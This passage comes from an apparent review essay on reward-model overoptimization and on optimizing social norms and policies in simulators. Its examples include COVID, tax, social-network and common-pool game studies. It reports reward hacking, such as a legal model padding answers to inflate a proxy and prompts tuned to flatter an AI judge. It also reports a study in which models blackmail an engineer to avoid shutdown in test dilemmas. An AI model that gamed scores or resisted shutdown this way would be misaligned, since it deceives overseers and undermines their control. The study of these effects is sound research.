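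For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-$n$ did. Gao and colleagues concluded that this divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods. They also acknowledged that a gold model leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula probably matters less than the general shape.

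Researchers disagree about whether the true reward must rise and then fall. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the exploitation of flawed scores as an inevitable result of optimizing against a score that compresses complicated human goals. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-$n$. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that that paper also describes conditions under which the true reward only rises, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers. Wahi concludes that an imperfect proxy doesn't by itself produce the rise and fall. Wahi's position is more convincing, and the small decision problems support it, since 80% of cases showed no drop.

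Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining the proxy on fresh data $k$ times during optimization would add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final true score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining and found that overoptimization shrank from one round to the next. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained.

Aouad and colleagues, whose theoretical limit on the gain came up earlier, also measured how the gain depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each one found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. This best achievable gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That growth is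 very slow, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 0.34, and the next tenfold increase would raise it by only 0.31. The pattern held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, it wasn't clear from the data whether the gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ or $\ln M$.

More data allows a designer to optimize harder before the true score peaks, but each further gain takes much more data. Earlier, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple rule for its effect.

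Simple scores can also be exploited. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that added up the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. The proxy score climbed steadily during training, while accuracy on separate questions fell from 50% to 7%. The model came to write so much that it usually hit the length limit before it got to "yes" or "no", and the share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't clearly show that the model became worse at law.

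The size of that failure depends on how the experimenter counts missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of the answers were correct and 40% were wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterward the average was about 0.035. By this measure the model was nearly useless before training and only slightly worse afterward, because it had been guessing from the start.

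### Improving a test score without improving behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in real model training at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models. Researchers there had a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on responses in which it behaves well.

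Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour lowered its rate of misbehaviour in the test cases only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

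A different data set lowered the test rate by as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, which hardly resembles the test, where the model itself has to act. The model trained on this set also did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

Nobody knows the true objective in this case. The audits are another imperfect measure, and the results come from a few older models at one company. The audit scores didn't improve, but they didn't get worse either, so this isn't overoptimization in the strict sense. The main harm is that the test becomes less informative. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A norm designer who tunes a tax code in one simulator and then cites that simulator's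 score as evidence has the same problem.

### When one search measures the same thing in different ways

All these experiments assume that the search uses one proxy consistently. Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, found that policy searches with agent-based models often don't. In a typical search, an evolutionary algorithm looks for good policies, a second program picks a winner from them, and a third calculates how certain the result is. If different people write these programs, one may measure welfare at the end of each run while another averages it over the whole run. Each program looks correct on its own, but the winning policy may not be the best by either measure.

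Zhang and colleagues' main real example is *EpidemiOptim* (2020), a toolbox for finding policies against epidemics. It keeps the epidemic models, cost functions and search algorithms in separate modules so that researchers from different fields can combine them. Zhang and colleagues read the code and found that it evaluates policies in three ways. During the search, the program averages costs over 30 random runs, with some randomness in the policy's actions. It then evaluates the best policies again without that randomness. Finally, it rescales the costs, adds them up and picks the policy with the lowest total, although the search never added the costs.

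In a small replica, a policy consists of two numbers, the infection level that triggers restrictions and the strength of those restrictions. The winning policy differed between the first and last stages in 64.2% of 500 independent searches.

This is less serious than it sounds, because nearly all the winners called for restrictions close to the maximum strength and differed mainly in when to start. The trigger could lie anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the average difference between the two stages was 0.44 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues consider this an important difference in timing, but they don't estimate the extra infections or costs it would cause. A search with several objectives also normally produces a set of trade-offs and leaves the final choice to a later rule. That rule should be stated openly, but using one isn't an error in itself.

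The disagreement did more damage in a model that Zhang and colleagues built for the purpose, in which a simulated resource grows and fluctuates. They chose this model because its welfare goes up and down over time. The inconsistent search chose a different policy from the consistent one in 83% of 300 repetitions, a figure they don't present as typical. By the consistent measure, the policies it chose in those cases gave lower welfare and a Gini index 0.05 higher.

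In a simulation of businesses, the top-ranked policy never changed in 300 repetitions, because measuring at the end and averaging over the run ranked the policies almost identically. In a model of wolves and sheep where the populations changed fairly steadily, rankings reversed about 10% of the time, compared with 91% in a model of neighborhood segregation with the same kind of mismatch. Extra simulation runs reduce noise but don't help much, because the stages still measure different things.

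The problem can remain even when outcomes change steadily in one direction, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues infer, because two rising curves can cross. For example, a policy that climbs slowly to 0.95 ends higher than one that quickly reaches 0.90 and stays there, but its average is lower.

Something similar happens in Montes and Sierra's tax society. At the final step, their equality code scores 0.95 and a 100% tax scores about 0.89. But the 100% tax makes nearly everyone equal at once, while a moderate tax takes several steps. Averaged over the ten steps, a 100% tax scores roughly 0.90, and a flat 27% tax scores only about 0.83 even if nobody evades. A designer who graded the whole path would therefore probably prefer the 100% tax. Montes and Sierra's search was consistent, but its result depends heavily on grading only the final state.

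Zhang and colleagues propose that every stage use a single shared function to compute the measure. In their tests, this removed the disagreement and added about 3% to the running time. It would also help reviewers check published code. They classified 17 of 23 published policy searches and estimate that more than half of those with available code compute the measure inconsistently, though the sample is small. A shared function guarantees only that every stage makes the same measurement, so the search will still optimize a poor measure of welfare if the function computes one.

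They also compared two policies for limiting pollution in a lake, both taken from the files of an earlier study. The policy the study highlighted met joint targets for economic benefit and reliability in 40% of 1,000 possible futures, and one chosen by a shared rule met them in 55%. But that rule selects for meeting those targets, so its policy was bound to do well on them. Its policy also had lower overall reliability, 0.90 compared with 1.00. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters than that the published policy was wrong.

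### From large networks to a dozen numbers

A norm search has far fewer ways to exploit a flaw than a large neural network. When the norm is a tax code with twelve numbers, the search can only set those numbers, whereas a network can find behaviour that nobody planned for. The norm is also fixed before the run starts, so it can't react to each new situation as the traffic and COVID networks did.

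But a search can find some exploits even when it has very little to adjust. Suppose a norm sets only how many cars per minute a traffic light lets onto a highway. If nearly all the cars are already on the highway, a search for the highest average speed may set this number to zero. Pan and colleagues saw this failure only in their larger networks, but here the search needs to try just the lowest value. Searches also went wrong with the two-number epidemic policies and the smallest decision problems, where there was similarly little to adjust.

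Wahi gives a general reason for this. The damage an optimizer can do depends on whether it can reach options that score far higher than they should. How far it can move from its starting point doesn't determine this, because a large error may lie close to the start and a distant region may be free of errors. Adding another adjustable number is the closest equivalent in norm design to making a network larger.

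The numerical results carry over much less well. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe particular reward models and would have to be measured again for any simulator. Even the measure of pressure is a poor fit, because a genetic algorithm, unlike best-of-$n$, doesn't choose from random candidates.

The benefit of more data may not apply to norms either. A gold model can label any answer, including the strange ones an optimizer produces, while a society has data only on norms it has tried.

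Norms written in ordinary language are closer to the language-model experiments. Wahi describes an automated search that rewrote the instructions for a system that looks for defects. The share of its explanations that an AI judge approved rose from 23% to 80%, because the new instructions copied vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Although the new instructions were readable, only a separate count of correctly identified defects could show this lack of improvement.

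## Checking simulators against data and against changed assumptions

In those experiments, the researchers could compute the true objective in every run. A government choosing a norm can't do that, so it usually judges a simulator by comparing its output with records of what happened under past norms. When a search selects a norm that no society has tried, a good match with those records is weak evidence that the simulator predicts that norm's effects correctly.

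### A simulated pandemic from 2021

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for better ways for the United States to respond to COVID-19. The study used the AI Economist, a Salesforce Research framework that trains, with reinforcement learning, both a government and the people or bodies it governs. Many newer simulators use language models instead, but this study reports a calibration, a robustness test and a long list of its own limitations, so readers can see which errors each kind of check can catch.

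The simulator has 51 state-level governments (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.) and one federal government. Each state sets its restrictions at one of ten levels and can change them at most once every 28 days. Every 90 days, the federal government chooses a direct payment of between 0 and about 55 dollars per person per day. The search adjusts the weights in two formulas that take current conditions, such as infections and unemployment, as inputs. One formula sets each state's restrictions, and the other sets the federal payment.

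Within each state, the disease spreads according to a standard epidemic model:

$$\text{new infections per day}=\beta\,\frac{S\,I}{n}$$

Here $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $I$ the number currently infected and $n$ the population. The transmission rate $\beta$ falls linearly as restrictions tighten, with a 29-day delay. Tighter restrictions also raise unemployment, but this effect fades over time. A state's economic output is about 321 dollars a day per active worker, plus whatever the federal government pays.

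Each government tries to maximize a weighted average of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output. Trott and colleagues set the weights so that each government's actual restrictions would look like its best available choice. This makes the comparison fairer, because a state that cared more about jobs isn't penalized for it. But they based the weights on simulated outcomes, so any error in the simulator also distorts the priorities attributed to real governments.

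The simulator was fitted to data through November 2020, and its settings were tuned on data from December. Its predictions explained 80% of the variance in unemployment and 39% of the variance in deaths in the 2020 data. In data from January to April 2021, they explained 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% of the variance in deaths.

The small drop for deaths suggests the epidemic model wasn't badly overfitted, but the model left about two-thirds of the variance unexplained in both periods. The 2021 test was also easier than a real forecast. Trott and colleagues gave the simulator the restrictions that states actually imposed in 2021, and they chose the start date and speed of vaccination to roughly match what happened.

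The optimized policies imposed stricter rules at the start of the pandemic and relaxed them sooner. In the simulator, this led to higher average unemployment but considerably fewer deaths. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 states. The federal government paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion under the real policies.

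### What the fit to past data leaves open

The comparison between the two sets of policies depends on whether the simulator correctly predicts the effect of changing the restrictions. Its low accuracy on deaths doesn't show whether the optimized policies were better, because errors that affect both sets equally cancel out.

The states followed different paths, which gives some information about the effect of restrictions. But governors tightened the rules when infections rose, and many people chose to stay home when they saw deaths rising, so the data mix the effect of the rules with the effect of fear. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data that could rule out a spurious correlation, and that the simulator extrapolates to situations nobody has seen.

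The saving on payments comes largely from the definition of federal welfare. A payment of $T$ dollars adds $T$ to a state's output. The federal index then subtracts $cT$, where $c$ is the cost of borrowing a dollar and is at least 1. The net effect on the federal total is $-(c-1)T$, which is never positive. So a payment can't raise federal welfare by helping a family pay its rent. It can do so only indirectly, by offsetting states' losses from restrictions and so encouraging them to impose more.

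When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy in the federal government's objective, the optimized payments rose more than a hundredfold, from 35 billion dollars to 4.4 trillion. Matching the simulator to data on deaths and unemployment can't show which amount is right, because the two amounts come from different objectives.

The optimized policies also had the benefit of hindsight. They started in March 2020, but the search tuned them in a simulator fitted to data from the rest of that year. Trott and colleagues say this stands in for scientific estimates and past experience that an adviser might have had. Real governments had much less information in March 2020, so part of the 4.7% may come from knowing how the pandemic would develop.

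### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Trott and colleagues tested whether the gains depended on exact calibration. They multiplied the effect that restrictions had on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15, and the effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. They then ran the real and the optimized policies under each combination, without retraining. The optimized policies kept their advantage under most combinations and lost it only when both effects were far from their calibrated values.

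This test is useful because even a 15% difference can matter. Suppose that in a hypothetical state $\beta$ is 0.16 without restrictions and strict rules lower it to 0.064. Infected people in the simulator recover after 14 days on average, so early in the outbreak each one infects about 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. If the rules are 15% less effective, $\beta$ falls only to 0.078, each infected person infects about 1.1 others, and the outbreak grows.

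The comparison somewhat favors the optimized policies, though, because they could react to the changed conditions while the real restrictions stayed the same. Real governors would also have reacted if the virus had spread faster.

A more basic limitation is that rescaling changes the numbers in the equations and leaves the equations themselves alone. Trott and colleagues list several features of the real world that their equations omit:

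- Infections don't cross state lines.
- A given level of restrictions always has the same effect, so people never tire of following the rules.
- Governments act rationally, always pursuing the best outcome by their own measure of welfare.

Each of these is a structural error that no version of the simulator in the grid corrects. For example, the equation leaves out infections that cross state lines. If a state has no infected people, $I$ is zero, so the equation gives zero new infections whatever the value of $\beta$, but visitors from a neighboring state could restart the outbreak. Correcting this requires another term in the equation.

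Fatigue poses a similar problem. Suppose restrictions work fully for six months and half as well after that. The correct multiplier is then 1 for the first period and 0.5 for the second, so no single multiplier fits both. The grid also went no lower than 0.85 for transmission, well above 0.5.

The assumption that governments are rational matters most for the payments. The simulated federal government can buy stricter rules because states respond to the money in whatever way maximizes their welfare. A real governor facing an election might take the money and still reopen the bars.

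These omissions could make the optimized policies look either better or worse than they are. If people tire of restrictions, imposing strict ones early and lifting them quickly may be wiser than it appears in the simulator. If infections cross state lines, lifting restrictions quickly is riskier than it appears. Finding out which effect is larger would require running the same policies in a simulator that includes both.

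### A rule that follows the calendar

Trott and colleagues kept the formulas simple so that people could read the weights. Most of the weights for the states make sense, such as those that push a state toward stricter rules when infections rise and looser ones when vaccinations rise. But the formula also shifts strongly toward looser rules as time passes, regardless of how the epidemic is progressing.

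The policy's reliance on the date may be a simulator artifact. Every training run started on March 22, 2020, and vaccines always arrived about 296 days later, so the date reliably predicted how the pandemic would develop. In a real pandemic with a late vaccine, a rule that relied on the date could relax restrictions too early. The sensitivity test couldn't expose this problem because it changed only the two responses and kept the same timetable. The problem became visible from reading the policy's weights, and Trott and colleagues suggest that a designer could make the policy rely less on elapsed time or ignore it.

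They call the study a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies for real policymaking, which seems right given the omissions they list.

### Language models in place of equations

A designer who simulates people with a language model doesn't have to write an equation for every reaction. The model receives a description of a new norm and responds to it, possibly in ways the designer never thought of. If it has learned from human writing how people reason about money or risk, it might respond sensibly to a tax that no country has tried. That would partly answer the Lucas critique, since the simulated behaviour could change along with the norm.

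*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to design income taxes. It simulates up to 100 workers using a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each worker has a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and chooses how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acts as the tax planner. It proposes changes to the rates in seven brackets based on how past tax schedules affected social welfare, then waits for the workers to adapt before trying again.

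Karten and colleagues matched the workers' earning power to US census data, and the fit is very good. But the best tax also depends on how people respond to it. A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which they use as a benchmark, makes this clear:

$$\text{marginal tax rate}=\frac{1-G}{1-G+a\,e}$$

$G$ is the weight society gives to extra income for the people affected, $a$ describes how quickly high incomes thin out, and $e$ measures how strongly taxable income responds to the tax. With $G=0$ and $a=2$, the best rate is 67% if $e$ is 0.25, 50% if $e$ is 0.5, and 33% if $e$ is 1. We can estimate $a$ from data on incomes, but a single snapshot of incomes isn't enough to estimate $e$.

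The main text does not compare these workers' responses to a tax change with those of real workers. Although the workers are language models, much of their response comes from a utility formula that the researchers wrote, which rewards income and penalizes hours worked. The researchers even tell a worker in its prompts that cutting its hours lowered its utility and that it should therefore work more.

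In the version with seven brackets, the planner's tax schedule scored 93% higher on social welfare than the actual US federal rates. Workers in this version lose utility when the language model judges that their persona would be dissatisfied with the tax, and a mismatch of one bracket is enough to cut utility by half. A schedule that merely turned dissatisfied workers into satisfied ones could therefore almost double the score. The abstract also describes the planner's taxes as better than Saez's solutions, but in the results the schedules based on Saez's method score higher. With seven brackets, their advantage over the US rates is 114%. (The researchers found that schedule by starting from the planner's own solution and adjusting it.)

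Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to human data in *PolicySim*. They simulated a social network to search for better rules about which posts users see, and trained a small language model on real Twitter activity to write and act like particular users. A bandit algorithm, which repeatedly tries options and gradually favors those that earn more reward, then learned which posts to recommend to whom.

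The trained agents chose the same kind of action as the real user, such as posting or sharing, 65.6% of the time. The same model without this training did so 60.6% of the time, and random choice 36.1%. To test the whole society, Huang and colleagues gave the agents news about the 2022 US Supreme Court ruling on abortion. The average opinion fell and then slowly rose, which they say matches the expected course of public opinion, though they give no opinion polls for comparison.

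In the simulation, the optimized recommendations raised the share of interactions between people with opposing views from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell. A similar search that controlled how widely posts spread cut the share of misinformed users from 40% to 24%, although a much simpler algorithm reduced it to 26%. Huang and colleagues tested these rules only in the simulator.

Even there, the optimized recommendations had the side effect of moving the average opinion from about 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, toward support for anti-abortion legislation. The reward doesn't penalize such a shift, but many people would object to a platform that caused one. Huang and colleagues write that the spread of opinions narrowed, but their table shows it rising from 0.47 to 0.48.

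The best evidence from past data comes from a study of the pandemic. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) had a language model play ten residents of the United Arab Emirates and estimate how restrictions would change where they went. They used mobile-phone data from the first year to convert these estimates into predictions of real movement, then tested the predictions on later months. The average error across six kinds of place was 20.7% lower than a standard statistical model's.

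However, this advantage comes almost entirely from workplaces, where the error fell from 70.5 to 7.6. The language model did worse for grocery shops, public transport and homes. Without workplaces, its average error would have been about 18% higher than the statistical model's. The test covered only ten dates. The researchers kept the later months out of the calibration, but the language model's training data probably included information about them.

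Koaik and colleagues also simulated one day in April 2020 under different restrictions. The simulated share of people staying home was 73% under looser rules, 93% under the actual rules and 95% under the strictest. These numbers are plausible, but nobody observed the two alternatives, and Koaik and colleagues say that such results don't establish causal effects.

### Realistic answers and unrealistic reactions

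A search compares norms, so it needs a simulator that gets the differences between them right. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulated people who give realistic answers also react realistically to interventions. They used an earlier experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 short interventions about climate change, such as writing a letter to a future generation, or to no intervention. The experiment then measured beliefs, support for climate policies, and how much tedious work people would do to have trees planted.

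Li and Ji gave three language models each participant's profile and the text of any intervention, and asked for that person's answers. On a 100-point scale, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for ordinary regressions fitted to the human data. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions'. These estimates were hardly more accurate in countries where the models' answers were more realistic (the correlation was 0.10).

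They then chose a prompt by how realistic its answers were, as a careful designer might. The winning prompt included answers from similar real people. It gave the most realistic answers in all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8 to 44 points. Another prompt, which led the model through a theory of how values shape behaviour, improved the estimates in 8 of the 9 combinations, but selecting for realistic answers would not reliably have found it. Realism was thus a poor proxy for accurate estimates of the effects.

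One reason is that the simulated people were too consistent. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with the work they did for trees. In one model the correlation was 0.39, and a different prompt raised it to 0.75. This matters for norm design because simulated citizens who approve of a tax may pay it more faithfully than real ones would.

Li and Ji tested small, older models without extra training, and only on climate questions, so current models may do better. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people who were getting help from AI agents, and found that more capable models weren't reliably more faithful. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*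 (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks, and combined pairs of complementary simulators as a first step toward closing it.

These simulators are easier to justify when a designer only needs to rank norms. Li and Ji cite earlier studies in which language models got the direction and order of effects right but exaggerated their size. If a simulator doubles every norm's effect on equality, the best norm for equality stays the same. But if the designer must weigh equality against something else, such as how much people work, doubling only one of the two effects can change which norm is best overall. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas before a study with real people.

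### Optimizing against simulated people

The most direct evidence on whether optimization exploits simulated people comes from chat assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant by reinforcement learning on conversations with a simulated user. Other language models scored the conversations to provide the reward. The simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a human in one version, and the same model further trained on real people's messages to chatbots in another.

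Training against the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 participants, people preferred the trained assistant to the original in only 50.6% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The same procedure with the user trained on human data produced an assistant that people preferred 58.1% of the time. The judges and the starting assistant were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the simulated user.

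The assistant also gained 12 points with the simulated user trained on human data, so its 20-point gain wasn't purely an exploit of one simulator. Real people didn't find it worse than the original, so this is wasted optimization rather than overoptimization in the strict sense. Using a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model trained on human data did, at least on a benchmark built from real conversations.

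A simulator with unreliable scores can still be useful if it exposes real flaws in a draft regulation. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score well under simulated versions of real regulations. The model mainly exploited weaknesses in the rules themselves and found 61% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed, though it may have read about some of them beforehand.

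The result from Suh and colleagues is encouraging for norm design because the human data came from conversations with other, older assistants, and the benefit still carried over to a new one. A simulator can therefore be useful somewhat beyond the conditions that produced its data. But a new chat assistant is a fairly small change from an old one, and Suh and colleagues warn that a simulated user must stay realistic as training changes the assistant. A search over tax codes can move much further from anything in the data in a single step.

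## Laboratory tests with human participants

Researchers can measure the reality gap directly when people can play under the optimized rule for half an hour. They first use simulated players to optimize a rule for sharing money. Then they recruit new people to play under it, pay them according to how well they do, and compare the outcome with the simulator's prediction.

The gap between a simulation and a laboratory test is narrower than the one a government would face. The same computer program usually runs the game for simulated and real players, so money grows at the same rate for both, and neither can hide it or move away. If someone turned Montes and Sierra's tax society into a laboratory game, the common fund would actually earn 5%, so that simulator artifact would no longer be an error. These tests therefore mainly check whether the simulated players behave like people.

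### A planner for a shared pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues designed a game with four players and a pool of 200 units (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025). In each round, a planner hands out some or all of the pool. Each player returns part of what they receive and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned amount grows by 40% as it goes back into the pool. The pool can't hold more than 200 units and can't recover once it is empty.

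If the planner hands out all 200 units and the players return 143, the pool refills completely and the players keep 57 between them. They could repeat this forever. But each player earns more in the current round by returning less, and if everyone does that, the pool runs out.

The norm in this game is the planner's rule for dividing the pool among the players. Koster and colleagues started with three simple rules. The first divides the pool equally, which lets players who return nothing share in what others return. The second divides it in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, so a player who returns nothing once gets nothing from then on. The third is an equal mix of the first two.

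To build the simulator, the researchers recorded 537 games that people played under a wide range of rules, including random ones and an early trained planner. They then trained neural networks to imitate the players using only the information a player would have (the current offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool). They used reinforcement learning to train another network, the planner, to maximize the total earnings of four of these virtual players over 40 rounds. The planner's training took 500,000 updates on batches of 256, or roughly 128 million simulated games, about five times the number of runs in a full-length search over tax codes.

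The first experiment had 640 new participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Gini index of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5%, all with four active players | About 0.1 |
| Even mixture | 30%, all with four active players | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60%, none with four active players | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65%, more than half with four active players | Just over 0.2 |

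Total earnings under the trained planner were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Inequality was low under the equal rule, but most of those games collapsed and left everyone with little.

For every rule, the human games also fell largely within the range that the simulator's virtual players had produced for earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. Koster and colleagues show this match in plots and don't give a single figure for the gap, but a flaw serious enough to cancel a 150% advantage would have been obvious. This is good evidence that a heavily optimized rule can keep its simulated advantage among real people.

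The experiment doesn't show whether the amount of optimization was right. The researchers picked the version of the planner that earned the most with virtual players and tested only that one on people, so nobody knows whether people would have earned more under a version with less training. They also chose the virtual players partly by outcome, keeping networks that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under the random rule. That could have biased the simulator, but the new participants were an independent check on it.

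### The rule that participants preferred

The planner was compared with weak alternatives, and the size of its advantage depends on that. Koster and colleagues studied its decisions and found that it shared the pool fairly equally when there was plenty and favored players who returned a lot when there was little. It also cut off players who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to bring them back.

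They turned the main idea into a rule with one adjustable number. If the pool holds $R$ units, the fraction that the rule divides equally is

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}$$

and the rest goes out in proportion to the previous round's returns. They tried about a hundred values of $k$ on the virtual players, and the highest earnings came at $k=22$. A full pool is then shared equally. At 190 units, the rule divides only 32% equally, and at 180 units only 10%, so it is almost purely proportional until the pool has nearly refilled.

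In a second experiment, again with 40 groups per rule, the simple rule and the trained planner both earned more than the proportional rule. Their earnings did not detectably differ, and the simple rule produced less inequality. The virtual players had predicted this even though their training data contained no games under the simple rule. They could therefore predict behaviour under a new norm, although that norm was a blend of two familiar ones.

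For a third experiment, the researchers trained new virtual players on 990 games, including many under the successful rules, and then trained a new planner on those players. They tested it against the simple rule with 80 groups each. The new planner produced higher earnings, but the simple rule again led to less inequality. Simulations with the virtual players had roughly predicted both results.

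Participants also rated the rule they had played under. They clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

The reality gap was small in this experiment, since the planner achieved higher total earnings with people, just as it did in the simulator. Proxy error remained, because the planner's objective was total earnings, which doesn't depend on who gets the money or whether anyone understands why. In a hypothetical example, one rule gives each of the four players 300 coins, and another gives them 600, 300, 250 and 150. A search for total earnings would choose the second rule, which yields 1,300 coins instead of 1,200, however accurately the simulator predicted both outcomes.

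The ratings probably exaggerate how much people disliked the planner's decisions, because some of the preference for the simple rule may come from how the two were explained. Each participant rated only one rule, so nobody compared them directly. Participants under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while the researchers deliberately told those under the planner only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. But a neural network with a memory of past rounds is hard to explain, and if people value a rule they can understand, that difficulty is a real disadvantage that total earnings don't measure.

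Players preferred the lower-scoring of two good rules. This isn't overoptimization in the strict sense, because there is no evidence that their approval fell as training went on.

Adding equality to the objective would help only if the designer knew how much weight to give it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues simulated planners with a penalty for inequality. As the penalty grew, both inequality and earnings fell. The researchers didn't ask participants to choose among these planners.

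A final experiment tested whether the planner's advantage would disappear once people got used to it. Groups played three games in a row, either under the new planner or under the proportional rule with fuller instructions. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Earnings were higher under the planner in all three games, and they rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. So experience made people cooperate more with this planner, at least over about 80 rounds.

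### Optimizing for votes

A designer can also make people's approval the objective. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with a simpler investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule divides the fund among them. Each group plays under two rules and then votes on which one to use in another paid game.

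The researchers trained virtual players to imitate both how people contributed and how they voted, then trained a planner to win those votes. Its rule paid people mainly according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. Players who contributed less than about half got almost nothing back. New participants compared it with several rivals:

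| Rival rule | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 61% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 57% |
| People trained to act as planner | 63% |

Before the vote, simulations with virtual players correctly predicted which of the first three rivals would be strongest. The rule based on the fraction contributed won a simulated tournament among many hand-written rules, and it was also the hardest of the three for the trained rule to beat among real people. When the richest player had 10 coins and the others had only 2 each, the trained rule got 47% of the votes against it, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

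The rational-player comparison directly tests behavioural misspecification. The two planners had the same game, objective and training method, but one learned from virtual players that imitated people and the other from simulated players that learned to maximize their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, the second planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, which seemed a good way to win a majority. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, leaving less for everyone, including the poorer players.

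With equal endowments, the two planners did about equally well, and the one trained on human data got 48% of the votes. The wrong model of behaviour therefore did real damage only when the rule had to take from one player to help the others, as many proposed tax codes must. Even so, 43% of participants preferred the planner trained on rational players, so the error did not make its rule useless.

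Another experiment seems more favorable to simulated players built without human data. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a planner on simulated players that gradually adjusted their contributions to earn more. The planner aimed to maximize the players' total earnings throughout their learning. In a test with 236 groups of people, it earned more than several standard formulas and performed consistently with the simulation.

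The human result from Balaguer and colleagues is weaker evidence than the voting study. They report it as a graph with a short description. When participants dropped out, the program replaced them with random moves, which made up 39% of all responses. Although the researchers removed these moves from the analysis, the people still playing had been reacting to them. The comparison also didn't include a planner trained on human data, so it doesn't contradict the finding that such data help.

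A vote captures more of what people want than total earnings do, but it is still a proxy. Three poorer players can outvote a richer one every time, and when a rule wins with 54.5% of the vote, many people preferred the alternative. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), largely the same researchers, acknowledge in their review *Deep mechanism design* that a simple majority can disregard legitimate minority views. The participants also voted after only two short games, so their votes are weak evidence about rules whose effects take longer to appear.

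### When the rule moves beyond the data

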